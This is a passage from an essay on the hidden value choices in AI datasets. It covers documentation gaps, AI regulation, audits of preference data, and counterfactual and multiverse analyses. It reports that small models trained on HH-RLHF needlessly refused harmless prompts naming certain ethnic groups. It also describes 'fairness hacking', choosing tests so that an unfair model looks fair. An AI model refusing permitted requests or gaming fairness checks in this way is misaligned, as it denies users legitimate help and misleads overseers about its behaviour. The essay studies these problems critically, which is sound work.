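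Geiger and colleagues didn't ask about data cleaning, or about how researchers chose the cut-offs used to label data automatically. They counted a doctor's diagnosis of high blood pressure as a human label. If a script had instead applied a researcher's cut-off to medical records, they counted the label as machine-made and asked nothing more about it. But whoever set the cut-off had to weigh missed cases against false alarms.

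These papers are old, but documentation may still be weakest for datasets that rely most on crowdsourced annotation. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.38 between crowdsourced annotation and the completeness of a dataset's documentation, and suggests that poor coordination is the reason.

Scheuerman and colleagues examined 113 datasets of images and videos, mostly from before 2021. People had annotated 63 of them. The documentation included some information about who the annotators were in 40 cases, but gave their demographics in only five. The researchers also studied how the datasets' creators described good data, and concluded that the creators valued efficiency, universality, impartiality and work on models, while neglecting care, context, their own standpoint and work on data.

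Calling a dataset "unbiased" can make a choice sound like a technical fact. The PASCAL VOC paper describes its object recognition dataset of personal photos as "very 'unbiased'" because nobody had taken the photos for research. VAIS, a dataset of ship images, avoids photos from the web because people tend to upload attractive ones. Both concerns are reasonable, but readers can't tell from "unbiased" alone which kinds of bias a team cared about.

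The creators' omissions are weaker evidence of their values than what they wrote. A team may have thought hard about context and then cut the passage to fit a page limit. Scheuerman and colleagues acknowledge that computer vision researchers might describe their own values differently.

### Forms that comply

Conferences can get researchers to document their datasets. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, opened a datasets track in 2021 and encouraged authors to include documentation. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) reports that 65% of the dataset papers in that track discussed the limits on generalising from their data, compared with 8% of those in journals that publish datasets. The two groups of papers differ in other ways, so the conference's policy may not explain the whole gap. By 2025, 86% of the track's 497 papers had a retrievable description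 in Croissant, a format that software can read, according to *Croissant Baker* (2026). *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) objects that the conference's policies still mainly emphasise descriptive details.

Documentation is less complete where nobody reviews it. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, analysed all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023 and found that only 31% had any text in their documentation, though these accounted for 95% of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had text in every section of the suggested template, but the section on biases, limitations and social impact made up only 2.1% of the documentation's text. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined automatically generated lists of the components of models on Hugging Face and found information about datasets in only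 39% of them.

A completed form may also omit information that readers need. In *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) assessed 25 datasets from the NeurIPS track using standards from digital curation, the work of looking after data for future users. Six had no datasheet or similar document. Some creators of the other 19 altered the standard form and left out essential details of how they prepared the data, and some answers were ambiguous or impossible to verify.

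The reviewers also disagreed about what counted as a good answer. One gave a dataset's discussion of ethics full marks, another partial marks and a third none. Disagreements fell from 32% of ratings in the training round to 7% in the last round as the team clarified its criteria. An auditor who scores documentation therefore needs a labelling scheme too, with the same problems as any other labelling scheme.

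Even a clear statement in a dataset's documentation may be false. In *TEDI*, Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025) checked the documentation of 114 datasets containing human voices against 143 questions, such as "Does the document mention that data subjects provided consent?" They stress that a "yes" shows only that the document mentions consent. They used a separate category for answers backed by evidence, such as a copy of the message participants received. A team that says it removed spam could provide similar evidence by publishing a random sample of the deleted pages.

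### Later releases often disclose less

In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored the documentation for 41 releases of language models that anyone can download. They checked for 24 kinds of information about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large collection of text. The average score was 8.9. Documentation did not consistently improve within model families. Between successive releases, the score fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven.

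A higher total score can also hide missing information. Meta's first Llama report named its data sources and the proportion of text from each. The Llama 3.1 report scored higher than the Llama 2 report because it gave more detail about how the data was filtered and processed, but it didn't restore the breakdown by source.

Of the 27 releases that offered little beyond the model itself, 14 met the criterion for explaining the purpose of data processing and 10 met the one for describing the methods. All 14 releases with substantial access to code and data met both, but none fully met the criterion for reporting the mix of languages, so even a well-documented filter can leave readers unsure whose languages remain. Islam and Zaman didn't assess preference data or other later training, so their scores don't show how well developers document the conversion of human feedback into pairs.

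### Why the reasons go missing

People can document only the choices they notice. For *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 dataset creators in 2022. One had helped create C4, the web dataset whose list of banned words removed many harmless pages. The team had deliberately used the list without changes. If they had edited it, the creator said, "then we were putting our own beliefs about what is and isn't bad." The team seems to have thought that borrowing the list avoided a value judgment, so they might not have mentioned the list even if a documentation form had included a question about value judgments.

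The creator also described pressure from Google's legal department. The company didn't want to say that some web content was better than other content, and it wouldn't let the team publish the cleaned dataset, only instructions for recreating it. A quality filter makes that comparison, so a developer whose lawyers want to avoid stating it has a reason to describe the filter as routine processing.

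Academic researchers have their own reasons to keep quiet about flaws in their data. Amir Zamir, who helped create two computer vision datasets, said that authors who list such flaws get more rejections, because reviewers copy the flaws into their reviews. It can also be unclear who is responsible for a dataset. Nine people worked on the project that produced C4, and none of them was "the dataset person". Orr and Crawford (2024) note in *Building Better Datasets*, a second article from the same interviews, that no one person may be able to vouch for every step.

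Only 18 of the 47 dataset creators contacted for interviews agreed to take part, and most of those worked at universities. Company employees were generally reluctant, so the interviews probably understate corporate secrecy.

Teams that document a dataset after finishing it also have to rely on memory. One creator told Orr and Crawford that his team had found an error late, had to start again and struggled to recreate its own process. Digital curators avoid some of this reliance on memory by following a written policy on what to keep and what to discard. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a running log of filtering policies, approvals and exceptions for particular sources. If software also logged every setting, the record would include default thresholds that nobody had thought about, but it wouldn't include a reason for them because there wasn't one.

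### What the law requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to manage their data in ways that suit the system's purpose. This requirement explicitly covers annotation, labelling, cleaning and aggregation. Developers must also examine the data for possible biases. An annex to the Act requires technical documentation that describes labelling procedures and cleaning methods, but this is for regulators and official assessors, and a job applicant would not normally see it.

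These duties don't apply yet, so no regulator has been able to enforce Article 10. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas.

The amendment may make some checks easier. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment gives companies a broader legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. A developer needs some information about ethnicity to find out whether a cleaning rule deletes one ethnic group's records more often than another's.

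Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required companies that release a new general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, to publish a summary of its training content using an official template. The template mostly covers sources, such as public datasets and scraped websites. Its questions about processing concern copyright and the removal of illegal content. A company can complete the template without explaining what it counts as high-quality text.

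California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, comes closer to requiring disclosure of the value judgment. Companies that offer generative AI to people in the state must publish a high-level summary of their training data, including whether they cleaned or otherwise modified the data and for what purpose. "We removed low-quality text to improve the model's answers" would probably be enough, although a court could interpret the requirement more strictly.

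Companies have some good reasons not to disclose more. A competitor could copy a filter that took months to develop, and spammers who knew the exact rules could write pages that pass them. These are reasons to show a threshold to an independent auditor instead of the public. They are much weaker reasons to withhold a general description of the kind of text a company considers good, since that would be of little use to a spammer.

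### What a partial record makes possible

Incomplete documentation can still help others find what its authors missed. The C4 team didn't explain whose idea of obscenity it had adopted, but it named the word list it used and published instructions for building the dataset. Dodge and colleagues could therefore rebuild the dataset without the word filter and examine the pages it had removed. Neither their work nor Argilla's discovery of the faulty scores in UltraFeedback depended on the original teams recognising the problems.

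Records also help the people who keep them. The creators of WorldStrat, a collection of satellite images, released the code that builds the dataset along with a long datasheet. One of them told Orr and Crawford that this had rescued the project several times, because the team could correct an error and run the code again.

Some details are more useful for later tests than others. A statement that a team values diversity gives an outsider almost nothing to check. A list of deleted pages with their scores would let an outsider try other thresholds and see whose writing each one removes, even if the team never explained its choice of threshold. Such a list can't always be public, since it may include private or illegal material, but a team can keep it for auditors. Links to datasets also break. In Scheuerman and colleagues' sample, 69 papers gave a web address for their dataset, but only 46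 of those papers had a link that still worked.

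## How can hidden choices be found and tested?

Auditors who have the data can look for hidden choices without relying on what its makers wrote down. They can look for patterns in what people preferred, change one part of a process to see what happens, or run the process under many combinations of choices.

### Reading the data for values

One approach is to label each text in a dataset with the value it expresses and count the labels. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) searched nine journals in philosophy and related fields for articles on "human value" and grouped the values they found under seven headings. Five annotators then used the headings to label 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of chatbot comparisons.

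| Value | Share of labelled texts |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 31% |
| Duty and accountability | 10% |
| Civility and tolerance | 8% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6% |
| Well-being and peace | 6% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3% |

The researchers trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. People checked 500 of its labels and judged 84% correct. Wisdom and knowledge was the most common value in all three datasets, with shares from 34% to 78%. Justice and rights was the least common, at under 2% in each. Obi and colleagues worry that models trained on this data will respond poorly in situations that call for the rarer values.

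However, the labels mostly describe what a conversation is about. A question about which branch of the US military is largest counted as wisdom and knowledge, and a question about where to get a flu vaccine counted as information seeking. A model learns from preference data through the difference between chosen and rejected responses, but the labels were almost equally common in both. Wisdom and knowledge made up 33.84% of the chosen texts and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice and rights made up 1.76% of both. The two texts in a pair share the same conversation up to the last reply, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens of each, so it may often have seen nearly identical text. The audit is good evidence of which topics the data covers, but very little evidence of which answers people preferred.

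Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read the chosen answers themselves. For the part of HH-RLHF meant to teach harmlessness, paid workers tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies and then said which of two replies was more harmful. Nobody gave them a definition of harm. Some asked about violent crimes, and one asked what the chatbot would write in alphabet soup. The auditors sorted about 4,200 of the preferred replies into three groups:

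| Preferred reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Refused, or explained why the request was harmful | 11.8% |
| Failed, for example by repeating the question or talking nonsense | 44.5% |
| Was harmful, but less so than the alternative | 43.7% |

A developer who trains a model on this data to make it harmless therefore also rewards a lot of confusion. The auditors sorted the conversations themselves and read each one only once, so the exact shares depend on their idea of harm. Their groups also have no obvious place for a friendly answer to the soup question.

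Reading thousands of conversations is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the search for patterns. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, developers write a list of principles (a constitution) and a model uses it to judge responses. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work backwards from the judgments to the principles:

1. A language model sees a pair of responses and the person's choice, and suggests rules that could explain it.
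2. Software groups similar rules.
3. It keeps one rule from each group.
4. A model applies each remaining rule to the pairs, and the researchers count how often it picks the response the person chose.
5. They keep the rules that do best.

To test the method, researchers reversed every choice in a small dataset. An ordinary AI judge then agreed with only 27% of the choices, while a judge that followed the extracted rules agreed with 66% on pairs the method hadn't seen. So the method can recover preferences that differ from the model's own.

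The researchers then tested suspicious rules on about 13,000 choices from three datasets. Picking the response that "emphasizes neutrality over providing information" matched people's choices 58% of the time in PRISM but 41% in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on chatbots' answers. Guessing would match 50%, so a developer who combined the two datasets would mix opposite preferences.

A rule that predicts people's choices may not be their reason for making them. Longer answers usually contain more detail, so "prefer the longer answer" and "prefer the more detailed answer" might fit the same data equally well. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may explain a dataset equally well and that their method doesn't show what caused the choices.

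In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for differences between responses before asking which responses people preferred. They convert each response in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe each difference using, on average, four out of 32 features. A language model names each feature from examples, and the researchers discard names that don't match where the feature occurs. They then estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

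Doing this in two stages separates what people preferred from what they had a chance to prefer. If both responses to every question about abortion were refusals, no one could show that they wanted an answer. PRISM's responses came from 21 models, and the pairs differed mostly in tone and in whether the model engaged with the question. Another dataset, Community Alignment, used a single model that was asked for responses with diverse values, and its pairs differed more in content. A team can check how the responses in each pair differ before paying anyone to choose between them.

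In data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Movva and colleagues reversed the choices in 1,000 LMArena pairs where people had tended to prefer an unsafe answer to a refusal. A reward model trained on the edited data scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9% with the unedited data, where guessing would score 25%. Its scores on other tests stayed about the same.

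The names of features can also mislead. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. When the researchers read examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the user's request. Someone who saw only the feature list could have concluded that the annotators didn't care about the environment. The features also captured only about two-thirds of what an ordinary reward model could predict about people's choices, so an audit of this kind can miss preferences that a chatbot will still learn.

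### Changing one thing at a time

An auditor can test whether something causes a difference by changing it, keeping everything else the same and comparing the results. The gender-swapped care notes were a test of this kind. Philosophers and statisticians call such comparisons counterfactual because they concern what would have happened if one fact had been different.

Chehbouni and colleagues took 50 prompts about discrimination from a test for needless refusals and wrote 50 versions of each, naming a different group every time. They gave the resulting 2,500 prompts to small models they had trained on HH-RLHF. One model refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with the word "young" and 20% of those with "older". Only the name of the group varied, so it must have made the difference.

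To see where this came from, they then removed every training example whose prompt named one of the 50 groups and retrained the models.

| Model | Safe prompts refused (all data) | Safe prompts refused (examples removed) | Unsafe prompts refused (all data) | Unsafe prompts refused (examples removed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34% | 23% | 61% | 49% |
| OPT | 26% | 21% | 63% | 59% |
| Pythia | 16% | 17% | 44% | 39% |

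Removing the examples made two of the three models less likely to refuse harmless requests, and all three less likely to refuse harmful ones. Which effect matters more is a value judgment. The researchers did not train a version with the same number of examples removed at random, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the groups' names. They chose old models because newer ones would already have had safety training from elsewhere.

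Counterfactual tests need a baseline. Suppose an auditor changes the name on 100 job applications, and an AI screener's decision changes for 12 of them. If 10 decisions also change when the screener is run twice on identical applications, the name probably had little effect. The auditor should also count changes in each direction, because if six applicants gain and six lose, the average stays the same.

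The auditor also has to decide whether a difference is justified, since the test detects justified and unjustified differences alike. If an AI judge picks a different essay when the order is reversed, that is an error, because the order doesn't affect how good the essays are. But changing "Mrs" to "Mr" should affect a doctor's advice about prostate screening, and shouldn't affect whether a summary mentions a fall.

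Testing one change at a time can also miss choices that overlap. Suppose a word list and a toxicity classifier would both delete the same page about sex education. If an auditor turns off only one of them, the other still deletes the page. Each test would suggest that the filter turned off made no difference to the page, although the page would remain if both were off.

### Varying every choice together

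A multiverse analysis avoids this problem by testing the choices in combination. The analyst lists the choices in a process and the reasonable options for each, then runs every combination. Psychologists introduced the method after many published findings in their field did not hold up. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) applied it to the fairness of machine learning in *One Model Many Scores*.

Their models used US census data to predict which low-income people had public health insurance. The researchers varied nine choices, such as whether the model was given a person's race, whether to drop small racial groups from the training data, how to group ages and what model output counted as a "yes". This gave 61,440 combinations. For each one, they measured how often the model correctly predicted insurance and how often it wrongly predicted it in each racial group. The fairness score was the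 largest gap between any two groups on either measure. A score of 0 means both rates were the same for every group, and 1 is the worst possible score.

The scores covered the full range from 0 to 1, and a model's accuracy was only weakly related to its fairness. How the data was divided into training and testing sets mattered most, accounting for 38% of the variation in fairness, though few engineers would expect this step to affect fairness. The interaction between this choice and the cutoff for a "yes" accounted for another 31%. The fairest cutoff depended on how the data had been divided, so varying the cutoff alone would have given a misleading answer.

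Simson and colleagues then tested each finished model in 28 ways. For example, they could compare white people with everyone else, compare every group separately, or test only on people in Los Angeles. For 94.5% of the models, the fairness score varied by at least 0.9 across the tests. One fairly typical model scored 0.64 under the original test and a perfect 0 under another. A company could therefore make an unfair model look fair without changing it, which the researchers call "fairness hacking".

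Part of this instability probably comes from very small groups. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, so the model's predictions for a handful of people could determine the largest gap. Leaving such groups out makes the score more stable, but the score then no longer reflects how the model treats the people in them. The study covers one task, and the researchers don't claim that the same choices matter most elsewhere.

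The method also works for labelling text. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) describes a reanalysis of a study that had used AI to classify sentences. The new team found choices that could be combined in 960 ways. The original study hadn't presented some of these decisions as choices, such as analysing a random 15,000 of its 44,905 sentences.

### A small audit from start to finish

A forum could run a multiverse analysis of its own moderation in a few days. All the numbers in this example are invented. Three AI models score every comment for abuse, from 0 to 1, and the forum removes comments with high scores. An engineer lists five choices in the process, each with two reasonable options:

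- **Definition:** swearing at nobody in particular counts as abuse, or it doesn't.
- **Context:** the models see only the comment, or also the message it answers.
- **Combining scores:** the forum uses the average of the three scores, or the highest.
- **Threshold:** the forum removes comments that score at least 0.5, or at least 0.8.
- **Spelling:** the software corrects misspellings first, or leaves them alone.

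Five two-way choices give 32 versions. The engineer tests them all on the same 1,000 recent comments, drawn at random. Only the definition, context and spelling change the models' input, so the models need to score the comments under just eight conditions. A spreadsheet can then apply both thresholds and both ways of combining scores to the saved results.

All 32 versions keep the same 820 comments and remove the same 60. Whether the other 120 are kept depends on the forum's choices. The strictest version removes 180 comments and the most lenient removes 60, so the forum could remove from 6% to 18% of comments without using an option that looks unreasonable.

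To find which choice drives the changes, the engineer compares versions that differ in only one respect. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, give a general formula for this, and a simple version for the forum is

importance of a choice = average, over all settings of the other choices, of the number of comments whose outcome changes.

The other four choices have 16 possible combinations, so the engineer makes 16 comparisons for each choice. The engineer counts the individual comments that change instead of comparing totals, since opposite changes could cancel out.

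| Choice | Average number of comments that change | Largest number in any comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 65 | 80 |
| Definition | 20 | 20 |
| Context | 15 | 30 |
| Combining scores | 15 | 15 |
| Spelling | 5 | 5 |

The threshold matters most. Context changes 30 comments when the threshold is 0.5 and none when it is 0.8, so its average effect is 15. An engineer who tested context only at 0.8 would have concluded that it made no difference. Rewolinski and colleagues suggest looking at the largest change as well as the average when rare failures would be serious.

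The forum's moderators now read the comments that changed. The 30 that depend on context are all jokes between friends or quotations from people complaining about abuse. Nobody wants to remove these, so leaving out the context was a mistake, and the engineer can correct it without asking anyone about values.

With the context included, 50 comments still depend on the threshold. The moderators judge 33 of them abusive and 17 harmless. A threshold of 0.5 removes all 50, including the 17 harmless ones, and a threshold of 0.8 keeps all 50, including the 33 abusive ones. If the two errors are equally bad, 0.5 is better, but if wrongly removing a comment is four times as bad as keeping an abusive one, the 17 removals count as 68 against 33 and 0.8 is better. The data don't measure how bad each error is. The head of moderation, who answers to the members for the forum's rules, should choose the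 threshold and publish the reason.

The definition affects only 20 comments, but 14 of them come from a discussion group for people with chronic pain, who swear about their illness. A rule against swearing would hardly be noticeable across the forum but could ruin that group, so the head of moderation should ask the group's members before deciding. The spelling option affects five comments, so the engineer can choose it and write down what it does.

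### Whose list of options is it?

One objection is that auditors bring their own values. Someone chose the seven headings in *Value Imprint*, and a list with separate headings for tradition or humour would have given different shares. The forum's engineer also chose which thresholds to compare, 0.5 and 0.8. The results would have varied more with 0.1 added and less with 0.8 left out.

Careful auditors can limit this problem. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied the values that 100 influential papers promoted. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier work and added other values as they read. With the starting list, they could see that no paper mentioned justice or autonomy, and by adding to it they could record values they hadn't expected. They admit that other researchers might have chosen somewhat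 different values. Their annotators agreed only moderately about which values appeared in a particular paper, but they agreed well about which were most common overall, so the broad conclusions of such an audit deserve more trust than its individual labels. They also found that automatic labelling favoured values that were easy to spot, which is a reason to be cautious about classifiers like the one in *Value Imprint*.

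A list of decisions drawn up in advance can leave out many of them. Bertran and colleagues sorted the decisions AI agents made in data analyses into 21 categories. When Balaji and colleagues re-examined 207 of those analyses, a third of the 1,120 decisions fitted none of the categories. Balaji and colleagues instead built their list from the decisions that agents and human teams had made.

Deciding which options are "defensible" is also hard. Simson and colleagues call dropping small racial groups from the data highly questionable, but they included it because researchers do it and they wanted to show its effects. That seems right for an audit meant to show how much common practice can change a result. An audit meant to help a team choose should leave out options nobody on the team would defend. In either case, auditors should publish their list so that someone who disagrees can add an option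 and run the analysis again. The same applies to the automated methods, because a language model writes the rules or names the features, but a person still decides which of them are "biases" or "unsafe". Reversing choices that favoured instructions for a crime is easy to justify, but some people would object to reversing those that favoured a sexual story between adults.

### What if a full audit costs too much?

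Ten two-way choices can be combined in 1,024 ways, and twenty in more than a million. Rescoring a comment costs very little, but retraining a large language model can cost millions of dollars, so it is impractical to retrain one a thousand times to test a filter.

A small random sample of the combinations can be enough to find the most important choices, but not to rank the minor ones. When Simson and colleagues used only 1% of their versions, about 614, their estimates of each choice's importance had a correlation of 0.996 with the full results. That figure depends mainly on a few large effects. The correlation between the two rankings, which gives minor choices as much weight as major ones, was only 0.53.

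The researchers suggest four levels of effort. A team can list its choices and think about the alternatives, test one finished model in several ways, run a sample of the possible combinations of choices, or run every combination. The first two take little effort even for a large model. A developer can also test filters on small models, as Chehbouni and colleagues did, but the effects may differ in large ones.

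If a team can't test everything, it should start with the choices that could do the most harm. The amount of harm depends on how many people a choice affects, how badly, and whether anyone can undo it. A wrongly deleted comment is easy to restore if the forum keeps a copy, but an eviction caused by a missed benefit payment is hard to reverse. Deciding which harm is worse is itself a value judgment, but a team can make it in an afternoon's discussion without any computing.

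Missing records can be a bigger obstacle than cost. In *Feeling fixes*, Keyes and Austin (2022) tried to audit a facial recognition dataset built from YouTube videos in which 38 transgender people had documented their transitions. The university that produced it had no notes and only fragments of email from before 2014. The researchers behind the dataset had told journalists that the videos' licences allowed reuse and that they had stopped sharing the data in 2014. Keyes and Austin found no video with such a licence, and the dataset was still online without a password in April 2021. They learned much of this from about 90 emails obtained under a public records law, which would not have required a private company to release them. Analysing the images would not have revealed what the researchers had told people.

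### Who should decide?

The most serious limit of all these methods is that finding a choice doesn't show how to make it. An audit can show what each option would do and to whom, but somebody still has to choose between them. Simson and colleagues warn against simply picking the combination of options with the best fairness score, since a good score doesn't prove that a system treats people fairly.

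When a choice turns out to be about a mistake, such as the missing context on the forum, the developer should make it. Experts should settle questions that need special knowledge, such as whether a phrase is an insult in a particular dialect or how dangerous a piece of medical advice is. Someone accountable for the result should decide which error is worse, or what a forum is for, after hearing from the people affected. These roles can overlap. For example, a member of the chronic pain group is an expert on how people there talk and also has a stake in the decision.

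The public can help choose even a chatbot's rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. Participants proposed rules online and voted on each other's proposals. About half of the ideas in the public constitution matched those in Anthropic's own, and the public version put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. Anthropic trained a small model on each constitution. The model trained on the public version showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well as the other model on the remaining tests.

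Even with public input, the organisers had to make choices. They decided whom to invite, which proposals to remove and which to merge. They also kept the rules that people with different outlooks agreed on, so a rule that mattered greatly to a minority but divided everyone else had little chance of being kept. They asked only Americans, although people in many countries use such chatbots.

Consultation can also make a decision look shared when it isn't. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) calls this "participation-washing" and distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. By that account, people who label data already participate through their work, usually without any say in the labels. Consultation should suit the setting, and participation as justice has to be genuine and long-term. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues,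 2022) adds that organisers should consider who benefits most from the exercise.

Before consulting a group on the forum, it helps to check whether its answer could change the decision. If the head of moderation has already promised advertisers that there will be no swearing, asking the chronic pain group would waste its members' time. Telling them about the rule and who made it would be more honest, and they would know whom to take their objections to.
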